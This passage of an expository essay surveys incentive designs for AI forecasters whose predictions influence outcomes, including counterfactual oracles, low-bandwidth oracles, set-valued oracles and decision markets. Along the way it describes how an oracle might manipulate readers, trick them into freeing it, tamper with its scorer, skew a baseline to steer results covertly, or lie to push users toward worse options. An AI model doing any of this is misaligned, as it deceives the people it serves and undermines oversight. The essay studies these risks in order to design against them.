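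The scheme requires an auditor who can tell what the true probability was, and Chan acknowledges that a false forecast may look just as plausible as a true one. It is also unclear how to penalize an algorithm. A developer can easily subtract a penalty from a model's training score, but calculating the penalty requires a trustworthy estimate of the true probability, and a developer who had one would have less need of the model. A forecaster on a fixed salary also has no reason to learn more about the event except to avoid fines.

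The audit can also treat a less accurate forecast as the honest one. In the election example, the audited forecaster reports 70%, the candidate's chance without a forecast. Once voters have read it, the chance is 66.8%. The fixed point of 67.5% would be more useful to a reader who wants to know what will happen now, but the auditor would fine the forecaster for reporting it.

### Forecasters who can also act

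A forecaster may be able to change the outcome by means other than its forecast. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) gives the example of a company that runs an internal prediction market on whether a product will be released successfully. An employee who has bet against the release gains by sabotaging it. *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) studies how much of this manipulation to expect and how it affects prices.

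Suppose the company pays each employee $1,000 times their quadratic score. An employee who reports a 30% chance that the product will launch on time receives $820 if it is late and only $20 if it is on time. Her forecast might have been honest, but she now has $800 to gain from a delay.

Shi and his co-authors call a payment scheme *principal-aligned* if it never rewards forecasters for actions that harm the person who hired them. One simple way to achieve this here is to pay every forecaster a bonus if the launch is on time. The bonus doesn't depend on the forecast, so the rule stays proper for anyone who can't influence the launch. A bonus of $2,000 is just enough to ensure that no forecast pays more after a delay than after an on-time launch.

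With 50 forecasters, the bonuses alone would cost $100,000. Shi and colleagues prove that some expense of this kind is unavoidable. In the worst case, a principal-aligned scheme costs more than an ordinary one by a factor proportional to the number of forecasters.

The bonus gives the forecaster a stake in the outcome, though the company shares that stake. It discourages sabotage but makes the original problem worse if forecasts affect the launch, for example because staff work harder on a product that people expect to succeed. If the fixed point is 70% and each point of forecast still adds 0.2 points to the true probability, the bonus raises the forecaster's best report from 76.7% to 93.3%, while the true chance of an on-time launch rises only to 74.7%. The bonus would therefore protect the product but make the forecasts much less reliable.

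An AI that can only answer questions has fewer ways to sabotage a launch, so a company using one might not need the bonus. An AI agent with access to the company's code and email would be in the same position as the employee.

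## Rewarding only the forecasts that nobody reads

If the newspaper rewarded its forecaster only for forecasts that nobody reads, the forecaster would gain nothing by influencing readers. Armstrong and O'Rorke call this design a *counterfactual oracle*.

Switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer would also stop it from being rewarded for its influence, but it would then have no reason to answer well. Armstrong and O'Rorke avoid this problem by hiding a few answers at random and scoring only those.

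### How the design works

Suppose the newspaper asks every week for the chance of a run on the bank. The oracle gives a number, and a random device then determines whether anyone reads it. In 19 weeks out of 20, the newspaper ends the oracle's session with a reward of zero before reading and publishing the number. In the remaining week nobody ever reads the number, an event that Armstrong and O'Rourke call an *erasure*. A program stores the number, checks after the week is over whether there was a run, and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule.

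Let *o* be the oracle's answer, *F* the quantity it forecasts and *H* the event that the newspaper hides the answer. The reward is *S*(*F*, *o*) if *H* happens and zero otherwise, so its expected value is

E[reward] = P(*H*) × E[*S*(*F*, *o*) | *H*]

The answer can't change P(*H*), so it affects only the second factor. That factor covers only the weeks when nobody reads the answer, and in those weeks *F* doesn't depend on *o*, as proper scoring rules require. The best answer is therefore *o* = E[*F* | *H*], the expected result given that nobody reads the answer.

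The oracle has to answer before the device decides whether the newspaper will publish, so it gives the same answer either way. An oracle that could predict the device would have no reason to take care over the published answers. A message that tricked readers into setting the oracle free would earn it no reward, because the session ends before they read it.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the design as two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't, with an arrow to the reward only from the second. According to *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), the system lacks the ability to influence the world whenever it has an incentive to do so.

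### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. When nobody saw the forecast, the companies earned 25, 24, and so on down to 0, with the earlier toy company earning 6. When a forecast was public, the company earned 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the forecast, the same formula as before. The network learned only from forecasts that were erased before anyone saw them.

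The network's error on the hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on the published ones did not. Under this reward, the right forecast for the toy company is 6, but publishing it raises the profit to 7.8. A published forecast would come true only if it were 10.5. If people ask about all 26 companies equally often, even a perfectly trained network has a mean squared error of about 19 on its published forecasts.

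So the oracle has no reason to manipulate anyone, but its published answer is wrong. The experiment confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test safety, because a network this simple couldn't have manipulated people no matter how it was rewarded.

The same thing would happen at the bank. If the chance of a run were 75% with no published forecast, the oracle would honestly report 75%. Publishing that number would raise the chance to 77%, even though the oracle would gain nothing from the increase.

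### What the design needs

The oracle must have no other way to influence its score. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, an essay that restates the design in machine learning terms, recommends storing the answer in a protected system, finding out the true result independently, and comparing the two with a simple formula. A commenter objected that the scorer is still a physical machine, so protecting it from a very capable oracle is as hard as confining the oracle. Another objection, from the online discussion *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles*, is that people couldn't check for tampering because they have promised not to look at the hidden answers. With a present-day forecaster that outputs a single percentage, the more likely danger is that someone with a bet on the bank falsifies the record of what happened.

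The scorer also needs a result to look up. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if somebody tries the treatment and records the outcome whenever an erasure happens.

After an erasure the editors have no forecast, so they will be tempted to ask a second oracle or rephrase the question for the first. If they do, the hidden answer no longer describes a world without forecasts. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* gives a hypothetical example in which OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle ignores the effect of its own forecast but must account for the effect of the other's.

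Suppose two newspapers publish forecasts about the toy company from separate oracles, and whenever one newspaper hides its forecast, investors react to the other's. Each oracle then does best to forecast 4.2 plus 60% of the other's number. Both can be right only if both forecast 10.5, the fixed point. At the bank, two such oracles could settle on 10% or on 90%. The newspapers could avoid this by using one random device to hide all their forecasts in the same week, but rivals might not agree to that.

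The reward for one question must also not depend on later questions. Otherwise, the oracle could use a published answer, which earns no reward, to make next month's hidden question easier. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow several questions at once, as long as the newspaper reads all the answers or hides them all.

Even when all of this holds, the oracle learns slowly. A newspaper that asked 1,000 questions a year and hid one in 20 answers would get only 50 scored answers. It could train the oracle on past events first and use the hidden answers to keep it up to date. Hiding answers at random works well for these updates, because the hidden questions are a fair sample of the ones people are asking now. One participant in *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* worried that the zero rewards for published answers would disrupt the oracle's training, and another suggested not training on those answers.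 Bengio and colleagues, inspired by a related idea, train their predictor on a fixed set of data, so they don't need to hide answers.

### A short list of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer but restricts what the oracle can say. A *low-bandwidth oracle* chooses from a list of answers that people have already judged safe, such as "yes" and "no" or the names of some companies, so it can't send a persuasive message that isn't on the list.

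The list limits the harm an answer can do, but the oracle still has a stake in the outcome because its reward depends on what happens after people read the answer. If the list were 10%, 60% and 90%, the bank's forecaster could still choose between a probable run and probable survival. A short list therefore helps most when publishing an answer doesn't change which answer is best. Armstrong and O'Rourke call such questions *top answer preserving*.

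For example, suppose investors ask which of the 26 toy companies will earn the most, and reward the oracle according to the final rank of the company it names. If being named raised a company's profit by 3%, only the company that was already going to earn 25 would come first after being named, since the runner-up would reach only 24.72. If being named raised a company's profit by 30%, any company that would otherwise have earned at least 20 would come first if named, so six different answers would earn the oracle the same top reward.

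Some useful questions have no obvious result to score. If a foundation asks which research project to fund and then funds the one the oracle names, it has nothing to compare that project with. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest that the foundation also fund a randomly chosen project and reward the oracle for how much better its choice does than the random one. The judgement of which project did better can be entirely subjective.

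A short list may also have too few answers for the question. Suppose people trust any message of up to 5 bits, which allows 32 answers, but the question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask two oracles for 5 bits each. But two messages that are safe separately might be dangerous together, and both oracles would gain if the combined message worked. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore advise splitting a question only if people can check and reward the first half of the answer before asking for the second.

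### Hiding the answer only in the model's assumptions

Real erasures leave readers without a forecast. Holtman proposes an oracle that avoids erasures by giving readers the best answer for an imagined world in which people always see a blank screen.

This oracle has to predict how people react to a blank screen without ever observing their reaction. Holtman suggests that it could learn from times when people received an answer to an unrelated question. If the newspaper published only a forecast about colds one week, that week would show fairly well how depositors behave without a forecast about their bank. But nobody can check an answer about an imagined world against a real outcome. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns that training might then favour an easily predicted picture of that world over an accurate one.

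*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) considers a similar approach for large language models. A user *conditions* such a model by giving it an observation and asking what would probably accompany or follow it. The user could include the observation that everyone ignored the model's forecast. But people rarely ignore a powerful forecaster, so the model might predict that something strange had happened, such as a deceptive AI taking control.

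A better observation, they suggest, is that people had promised to ignore the forecast if a random number generator produced a certain number, and that it did. The model might still assign some probability, say 1 in 10,000, to someone having rigged the generator. If the number would normally come up once in a million draws, its appearance raises that probability to about 99%, compared with only about 0.2% if it would normally come up once in 20 draws. A user could therefore greatly reduce this problem by choosing a number that comes up often.

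Even with a common signal, the model may expect other AI systems to predict what it would have said, and people to act on those predictions. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that to avoid this, the model would probably have to describe a world with no powerful AI, and they are generally pessimistic about relying on an ignored output. A forecast for such a world would be a poor guide to next week at a bank whose depositors can all consult AI forecasters. Asking only about times before the model existed would also prevent its answers from influencing what they describe, but the newspaper's readers want to know about the future.

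### The wrong world

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to asking an oracle the counterfactual question of what will happen if the asker never learns the answer. Someone who asks this and then reads the answer makes her own assumption false, as she knew she would when she asked. If the result depends on what she comes to believe, the oracle has described a situation she is not in. Heitzig thinks people consult an oracle precisely because they want its answer to affect what they do. Heitzig would instead have the oracle report a set of values picked by a fixed rule.

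The objection holds for an investor in the toy company. She reads 6 and the company earns 7.8, so she may sell shares she should have kept. If she alone knew how other investors react, she could correct the forecast to 7.8. But if all investors made this correction, they would react to 7.8 instead of 6, and the profit would be 8.88. Further rounds of correction would bring them to the fixed point.

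The objection doesn't apply when the forecast can't affect the result, as with rain. It also matters less when the user wants the answer as a starting point for changing what happens. Holtman observes that people who ask an oracle about future risks want self-defeating predictions. A bank regulator who asks in private needs to know how likely a run is if she does nothing. If the oracle gives a probability of 75% and she then prevents the run, nobody would count that as an error in the forecast.

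Forecasting what would happen if nobody read the forecast can also save labour. Suppose the newspaper asks the oracle what its analyst would write about the bank after a month's work. If the forecast is erased unread, the analyst does the work and the scorer compares her report with the forecast. Otherwise, the newspaper can use the forecast without waiting a month, and the analyst never writes the report.

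### Patients without a score

Medicine already has a version of this design. Doctors use risk scores to decide whom to treat, and successful treatment then makes the scores look too high. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. If doctors treat patients in proportion to their scores, a score of 30% could be a fixed point, because it leads to a mild treatment that leaves the risk at 30%.

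The accurate score of 30% is worse for this patient than the score of 50%, which predicts the risk if nobody reads the forecast. If a score of 30% leads to half the full treatment, a score of 50% leads to five-sixths of it, which lowers the risk to about 17% and makes the 50% forecast wrong.

To estimate that 50%, a hospital needs some patients whose treatment the score hasn't influenced. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) points out that a randomly chosen group without scores would give an unbiased estimate, much as a clinical trial does. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply the idea to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure in pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, which lowers their risk. If a hospital updated the score using those women's results, the updated score could treat real warning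 signs as harmless. The researchers propose withholding the score from some women, who would still receive the best care available without it.

Those women are worse off, since their doctors are less likely to give aspirin to the ones who need it. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the total harm from the scheme need not grow faster than the population to the power of two-thirds. With a thousand times as many patients, the total would be about a hundred times as high, or a tenth as much per patient. The researchers argue that giving every patient a score can be less ethical than withholding some, because errors then spread to everyone.

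*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) is more cautious. It holds that withholding scores must not expose patients to an unacceptable risk of harm, and that whether it is justified depends on the setting. It also accepts that withholding may be the only workable way to update a score when the hospital has no record of which treatments the score prompted. A hospital that used Holtman's version would not withhold any scores, but it would have no patients without scores to check its estimates against.

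## Choosing among forecasts that would each come true

In an example from Heitzig, a founder asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, which will affect how hard everyone works and how much money the start-up receives. If the oracle announces 10%, 80% or 90%, that number becomes the true probability. An oracle that only had to be accurate could therefore report any of the three.

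The founder asked how likely her company was to succeed, but that depends on the oracle's answer. The company will probably fail if the oracle reports 10% and probably succeed if it reports 90%. Whatever leads the oracle to choose one number therefore strongly influences whether the company succeeds, and her question gives no reason to prefer either.

### What the theorem of 1954 left open

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, distinguished private predictions, which can't affect events, from public ones, which can. They studied when a public prediction about prices would still come true. Herbert Simon studied the same question for elections, where a forecast can draw voters to the leader or to the underdog. Their proofs established that at least one self-consistent forecast exists, but there can be more than one, and in the founder's case there are three.

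The proofs also gave no practical way to find such a forecast. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster can always find one efficiently from data if it can randomise, even when outcomes change abruptly with the forecast. Suppose a road has a 70% chance of a jam if the published forecast is 50% or lower, and a 30% chance if it is higher, because drivers then avoid the road. No single published forecast would match the resulting chance of a jam. But if a service publishes 50% on half of all days, chosen at random, and 50.1% on the others, jams will occur on about half of all days, and its forecasts will be accurate when rounded to whole percentages.

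Perdomo also shows that a self-consistent forecast can be as uninformative as possible. For example, everyone might attend a party if the forecast chance of its going ahead is above 50%, and nobody if it is below. At exactly 50%, the guests toss a coin to decide. Forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100% would each come true, but 50% leaves the most uncertainty and the other two leave none. A good public forecast therefore has to meet some standard besides self-consistency.

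### Letting the score or the training choose

If the founder's oracle picks whichever of the three numbers has the best expected accuracy score, it will never pick 80%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any strictly proper scoring rule, a fixed point that lies between others scores worse than at least one of them. Under the quadratic score, 80% scores 0.68, while 10% and 90% tie at 0.82, as in the bank run. If the optimistic forecast were 88% instead of 90%, it would score only 0.79. The oracle would then choose 10% and tell the founder that she would probably fail, because failure would be easier to predict than success.

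If the forecaster learns by repeated retraining, its starting point determines which forecast it settles on, as in the bank example. In Heitzig's example, it ends at 10% from anywhere below 80%, and at 90% from anywhere above. Treutlein and Hudson show that retraining settles on a fixed point if a small change in the forecast near that point moves the outcome by less than the change itself. In Heitzig's example, raising the forecast by one point moves the outcome by about 0.49 points near 10% and 0.79 points near 90%, so errors shrink. Near 80% it moves the outcome by 1.17 points, so errors grow.

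Once the forecaster has settled on one of these forecasts, the data will keep confirming it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner therefore compare such stable points to echo chambers. The problem disappears if the forecast's influence is weak enough that any change in the forecast moves the outcome by a smaller amount, because there is then only one fixed point.

The starting point may also matter less when a model makes many forecasts at once. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that part of what the model predicts, such as an item's intrinsic quality, doesn't depend on the model. He proves that suitably regularised retraining then converges to the direction of that stable signal, however strong the model's influence is. For a model that rates thousands of start-ups, this roughly means that retraining will recover which ones are better. It doesn't determine how high the forecasts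 should be, so a single founder still wouldn't know whether to expect 10% or 90%.

### Writing the criterion down in advance

Bengio and colleagues have a separate program, not the predictor, choose which forecast to release. The program uses the predictor to estimate what would happen if each candidate number were released, then looks for candidates that match their predicted outcomes. If several match, it must choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit. If none matches, as with the traffic forecast, it can release one that comes close. A forecast of 50% has the smallest possible error in that case, 20 points.

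One criterion they accept is the size of this mismatch, which can't separate the founder's three numbers because all of them match exactly. Another is a preference for the candidate with the lowest predicted probability of harm. This could separate the numbers, but somebody has to define harm. If harm means the company failing, the program will announce 90%. But suppose investors would put in $200,000 after a forecast of 10% and $5 million after one of 90%, and would lose everything if the company failed. Their expected loss would be $180,000 after the first forecast and $500,000 after the second, so a program told to minimize investors' expected losses would announce 10%.

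Such a program favours some outcomes over others by design. The founder can read the criterion and object to it, which she couldn't do with a preference hidden in a scoring rule or a starting point. This seems the best of these three methods when people agree on what to avoid, as they might about a bank run, but it is much less satisfactory when the people affected want different things. It also relies on the predictor's estimates of harm, so an error in those estimates can determine which forecast the public sees.

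### Answering with a range

Heitzig's alternative is to report a set of probabilities chosen by a fixed mathematical rule. The obvious rule, that the set must contain the probability of success after the announcement, is not enough. The set containing only 10% and the set containing only 90% both satisfy it, so the oracle would still have to choose between them. The range from 0% to 100% also satisfies it but gives no information.

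Heitzig therefore asks for more. Someone who hears a range may act on only part of it, as an optimistic investor might act on the top end. The answer should hold up whichever part readers adopt, and it should contain only probabilities that some reading would produce. Let *f*(*C*) be the probability of success if readers act on the set *C*. The requirement is

*C* = { *f*(*C*′) : *C*′ ⊆ *C* }

where *C*′ runs over every part of *C*, including the empty set, which stands for no answer at all. Several sets may meet this requirement, and the oracle reports the smallest.

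It can build that set from nothing. In Heitzig's example, the start-up has a 40% chance of success if the oracle gives no answer, and a single announced probability *p* changes the chance to

*g*(*p*) = *p* − (25/36)(3*p* + 1)(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.8)(*p* − 0.9)

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose readers treat a set of numbers as the midpoint between its highest and lowest. The set starts with the no-answer baseline of 40%. If readers acted on 40%, the chance would fall to 31%, so the oracle adds 31% to the set. Readers could now act on 31% alone, which would lead to 23%, or on both numbers, which would lead to 27%. The oracle adds these and repeats the process until no new numbers appear.

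The list soon becomes long, so Heitzig also gives a version that fills the gaps at every step and reports an interval. The interval starts at 40% alone and widens to 31–40%, then 23–40%, 17–40%, 14–40% and 12–40%. The lower end keeps falling towards 10% but never passes it, because when readers act on a forecast of 10%, the result is 10%, so the oracle's answer is 10–40%.

If the founder and her investors consider the whole range and act on its midpoint, 25%, the chance of success is 18%. It is 31% if they act only on the top end and 10% if they act only on the bottom end. Every result lies within the range of 10% to 40%, but the upper end is slightly too high, since no way of acting on the range leads to a probability above 31%.

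### What is proved, and on what assumptions

A smallest self-consistent set always exists. Heitzig's proof relies on the fact that adding numbers to an answer never rules out a way of reading it, so the list of possible results cannot shrink. A theorem by Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski guarantees that any process with this property has a smallest set that it leaves unchanged. Unlike the proofs of 1954, this one doesn't require outcomes to respond continuously to the forecast. For the traffic forecast, where no single number comes true, the method gives an interval of 30–70% if the chance of a jam without a forecast is 70%.

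The set is never empty, because it always contains the baseline. If the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, as with rain, the set contains only the ordinary probability. It covers everything from 0% to 100% only if every other self-consistent set does too.

Describing the answer as an interval from the baseline to an equilibrium requires further assumptions. A higher forecast must never lower the outcome, and the outcome must respond continuously to the forecast. Announcing a range must also never cause a result outside those that its individual numbers would cause. Heitzig's own version of the start-up example breaks this last condition, because ambiguity unsettles the founder and pulls the result back towards 40%. The smallest set then contains every value from 10% to about 26% and separate points above that, which would be hard to communicate.

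All these results also assume that the oracle has an estimate of what would happen after each possible answer. They show which set follows from those estimates, but not whether the estimates are right.

### How much choice is left

Heitzig wants to leave the oracle nothing to choose, but the designer still has to choose the rule. The smallest set contains neither 80% nor 90%, so the founder would never learn that a confident forecast would have come true. Heitzig defends leaving these numbers out by arguing that someone who starts from the baseline and keeps revising her forecast wouldn't arrive at them. The founder might still have wanted to know about them. Heitzig also offers an even-handed rule, which starts from the baseline and every self-consistent number together and gives 10–90% here. It is still unclear which rule is better.

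Choosing one rule for all questions is still much safer than choosing an answer each time. A designer who chose the smallest set as the rule could hardly foresee which companies the rule would help over the next ten years. An oracle that chose among 10%, 80% and 90% separately for each founder could favour whichever outcome it had come to prefer.

The baseline, the oracle's estimate of the start-up's chance of success without an answer, is a weaker point. If the baseline is 79%, repeated revision lowers the forecast to 10%. The oracle then reports 10–79%, and readers who act on the midpoint bring about a 35% chance of success. If the baseline is 81%, revision raises the forecast to 90%, the oracle reports 81–90%, and the chance becomes 86%. A two-point error in the baseline, accidental or deliberate, would therefore change the start-up's chances by about 50 points. An oracle with a hidden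 preference could influence the outcome by slightly altering the baseline, without choosing the answer itself.

Even with a correct baseline, the answer may do harm. The founder had a 40% chance before anyone consulted the oracle, but acting on the range of 10–40% lowers that to 18%. The oracle gained nothing from this, but she would have been better off without its answer. The even-handed range would have given her about a 42% chance, mainly because its midpoint is 50%.

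Whether a range is useful depends on the decision. An investor who needs at least a 50% chance of success can reject the start-up if the forecast is 10–40%, but that range barely helps one who needs 25%. Heitzig suggests using ranges in safety checks, where a system could withhold an answer or refer it to a person if the upper end of the predicted risk was too high. For ordinary forecasts, the method can be vaguer than necessary. The toy company that earns 6 without a forecast has only one fixed point, 10.5, so there is no choice between forecasts to remove. Heitzig's interval would still run from 6 to 10.5, and investors who acted on its midpoint would bring about a profit of 9.15.

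A range is also hard to score. If the oracle reports 10–40% and the company fails, the failure is compatible with every number in the range and with most numbers outside it. Heitzig proposes scoring the predictions used to calculate the range instead. A network predicts a single probability for each answer the oracle might give, and a separate program works out the range from those predictions. Developers can then score the network with an ordinary proper scoring rule, as long as training never adjusts the network based on which range the program produces.

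This leaves most of the network's predictions untested, because developers can observe what happens only after the answer that the oracle gives. To arrive at 10–40%, the program needs predictions of what would happen after announcing 40%, 31%, 23% and so on, but developers can observe the result of only one announcement to the founder's company. They could test the baseline by withholding the answer from some similar start-ups at random, as hospitals might withhold risk scores. To test the other predictions, they would have to give different numbers to randomly chosen founders, including numbers that the oracle would not have chosen.

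## Forecasting the result of each option open to the user

The oracle's number affects the founder's company only through what she and her investors do after hearing it. She could therefore avoid the choice among 10%, 80% and 90% by asking how likely success is if they invest $200,000 and how likely it is if they invest $5 million.

A *conditional forecast* gives a separate probability for each option. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, an October 2025 paper by Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, illustrates the benefit with Covid-19. Suppose officials impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%, and many infections follow if and only if they don't impose it. Any single forecast then leads to a decision that makes it inaccurate. But a forecast of 100% without distancing and 0% with it is correct whatever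 the officials decide.

Boeken and colleagues prove that a causal diagram guarantees a correct conditional forecast only if every path from the forecast to the outcome runs through the listed options. The user therefore has to describe her options in enough detail to meet this condition. In Hudson's example, a professor asks how much she would enjoy lunch at each nearby restaurant. A forecast that she won't enjoy one of them may lead her to order something cheap there, so the forecast affects her meal even after she has chosen the restaurant.

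A forecaster that predicts the result of each option open to the user becomes an advisor, because the user will normally take the option with the best forecast. The advisor can no longer change the result of any one option, but it can influence which option the user tries, and she can check only the forecast for that option.

### Talking the user out of the better option

In 2010 the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed how an expert can exploit this. To put their example in the founder's terms, suppose her product has a 50% chance of success if she launches it at home and a 25% chance if she launches it abroad. She pays an expert according to the logarithmic score of the forecast for the launch she chooses. If the expert is honest, she launches at home and the expert's expected score is about −0.69. If the expert says the chance at home is only 20%, she launches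 abroad and the expected score rises to about −0.56.

The expert's lie about the home market halves her chance of success, and she can't detect it because she never launches there. She can only test the forecast of 25% abroad, which is honest. The expert has no stake in foreign markets and steers her there only because a likely failure is easier to predict than a toss-up.

Changing the scoring formula doesn't help. Under any strictly proper scoring rule that treats success and failure alike, an honest expert's expected score is lowest when the user takes an option with an even chance of success. If that is the best option, the expert would score higher if the user took a worse one. Under the quadratic score, an honest expert can expect 0.5 from the home launch and 0.625 from the foreign launch. Othman and Sandholm proved that no rule of this kind reliably leads a user to her preferred option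 if she always takes the one that looks best.

The problem also affects *decision markets*, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. Experts bet on the result of each option, the user takes the option that the market favours, and the market cancels all bets on the others. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a 40% chance. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but believes that solar has only a one-third chance.

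The market pays experts for improving its forecasts. If this expert corrects only the solar forecast, the company chooses wind, whose forecast she has not improved, and she earns nothing. If she also falsely says that wind is certain to fail, the company chooses solar and she earns 0.22 on average for her correction. She therefore gains by steering the company to the investment she knows is worse.

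A learning system can discover such tricks by trial and error. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) simulated single agents advising a user who always took the option with the best forecast. Depending on their initial settings, some agents learned to report fairly honestly and others to manipulate the user much as Othman and Sandholm had expected.

### Sometimes taking the worse option

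The expert can lie about the home launch because the founder will never test that forecast. In *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (2011), Yiling Chen and her co-authors propose fixing this by giving every option some chance of being chosen and dividing the expert's score by that chance.

Suppose the founder takes the option with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other option 5% of the time. When she takes the option she rarely chooses, she multiplies the expert's score by 20. This offsets the rarity of that choice, so the expert expects to earn the same as if she had tested both forecasts. Under the quadratic score, an honest expert expects to earn 0.5 + 0.625 = 1.125. An expert who claims 20% for the home launch expects to earn only 0.32 + 0.625 = 0.945, even though the founder then usually goes abroad.

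Chen and colleagues compare the user to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare for every question if any of them might be marked and the rarely marked ones count for more. Chen and colleagues also prove that a decision market must give every option some chance of being chosen. If an option has no chance, two experts who disagree only about that option expect the same score from any given report, so no scoring formula can make honesty the best strategy for both.

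With this method, the founder must sometimes act against good advice. In this example, that lowers her chance of success only from 50% to 48.75%. But a patient is unlikely to agree to a 5% chance of having the more dangerous of two operations. And an expert who suspects that the user will ignore the random draw when it picks the worse option no longer has an incentive to be honest.

If the user has only a one in 1,000 chance of taking an option, she has to multiply the score for that option by 1,000, so the expert could owe a fortune for one bad forecast, or the user could owe one for a good forecast. An AI developer would also need about 1,000 decisions to get one scored forecast of the rare option. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring experts on something the user can observe whichever option she takes. The founder might ask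 for forecasts of customer surveys in both countries and always launch where the prospects looked better, though the quality of her decision would depend on how well the surveys predict the results of launching.

Random choice also removes only the stake that the scoring creates. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), a later paper that reviews this line of research, notes that the remedy is unavailable when the stake is intrinsic to the agent. An AI system that preferred foreign launches could still raise the chance of one from 5% to 95% by lying about the home launch. It would do so if it valued that change more than the 0.18 points it would lose by lying.

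### Paying by result

A user who can't risk choosing at random can give the expert a share of whatever she earns. The expert then gains most when she takes the best option, and has no reason to prefer an option that will predictably fail. The expert is no longer disinterested, but its stake in the outcome is the same as the user's.

The advisor's share has to cover losses as well as gains. The investment advisor chose a gamble because she received 20% of the profits. If she had also paid 20% of any loss, the gamble would have been worth $500 to her on average and the safe investment $1,000, so she would have recommended the safe investment.

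Oesterheld and Conitzer show in *Decision Scoring Rules* that the user can also learn how good a result the expert expects. Suppose the founder sells the expert shares that each pay $1 if the launch succeeds. The first costs 1 cent, the second 2 cents, and so on. An expert who recommends the home launch will buy 50 shares, because the next would cost 51 cents and be worth only 50, and will make $12.25 on average. The expert would average only $3 by recommending the foreign launch and buying 25 shares. The founder can therefore follow the recommendation and read the expert's estimate of the chance of success from the number of shares bought.

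They also prove that the user can't in general give the expert a positive reason to be truthful about anything else. If she paid extra for accurate forecasts of the risk of a lawsuit, for instance, the expert would start to favour launches whose legal risks were easy to predict. In their starkest example, the best option has several equally likely outcomes and another option is certain to turn out badly, so an expert paid only for accuracy always recommends the bad option.

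Boeken and colleagues found a way to avoid this problem for users who know that their options differ by at least a certain amount. The user measures her results on a scale from 0 to 1, pays the expert an amount equal to the result, and adds a bonus for accuracy that is smaller than the minimum difference. The bonus is too small to change which option the expert recommends, but the expert still does best by forecasting that option's result honestly.

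If the user overestimates the difference, however, the bonus can again lead the expert to recommend a worse option because it is easier to forecast. Suppose one option has equal chances of earning 0 and 1, and another is certain to earn 0.48. With an accuracy bonus of up to 0.1, based on a quadratic score that runs from 0 to 1, the expert makes 0.575 on average by recommending the first option and 0.58 by recommending the second. The expert therefore recommends the second, and the user loses 0.02 on average.

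Rewarding an AI by result also requires the user to express what she wants as a number. That is easy for a founder who wants profit and much harder for someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave her job. Hudson adds that the method can fail when the outcome changes the user's preferences or her ability to report them honestly. Like the recommenders, an AI rewarded according to its user's satisfaction would receive more reward if it made her easier to please.

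Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that when there are several experts, and each might know anything at all about the options, none of them can be allowed to profit if the user's project fails. A market that guides decisions can't safely let traders bet against an event or pay them for correcting the crowd's forecast, as a prediction market does. It will therefore also tend to pay experts who had nothing useful to add.

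### Cancelling an interest that the user knows about

Sometimes the expert already has a stake and the user knows what it is. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Craig Boutilier imagines a mayor deciding whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a private banquet hall. She asks the weather forecaster for the chance of rain, but the forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback if the mayor chooses the hall.

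Suppose the kickback is $40. The mayor pays the forecaster by a proper scoring rule and deducts $40 whenever she chooses the hall. The two cancel out, leaving the forecaster with an ordinary proper score and no reason to exaggerate the rain. The mayor doesn't need to reveal how much rain would make her choose the hall, as long as the forecaster trusts her to make the right deduction.

The forecaster may prefer to say nothing if she expects the mayor to choose the hall anyway. To ensure she takes part, the mayor might have to raise her fee by as much as the kickback. The method is therefore cheapest when the expert has little stake in the outcome or mostly wants what the user wants. The extra cost grows with the number of experts who have a stake.

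The mayor may also know the kickback only roughly. Boutilier shows that if she knows each of the forecaster's benefits to within a range of $10, the forecaster can gain at most $20 by lying, or $10 if the mayor always uses the same point in the range, such as the middle. A lie matters only if it changes her decision, so she can limit the damage by choosing a score that penalizes errors most heavily near the chance of rain at which she would switch to the hall.

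The method assumes that the decision doesn't affect the event, as when someone moves a ceremony because of rain. Because the founder's decision affects the result, the method wouldn't stop the expert from favouring predictable launches. It is also of limited use for AI advisors. A developer could subtract sales commissions from a training reward that included them, but it would be simpler to leave them out. A developer couldn't subtract the effect of a preference that nobody knows the model has acquired.

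### Paying two experts for the difference between them

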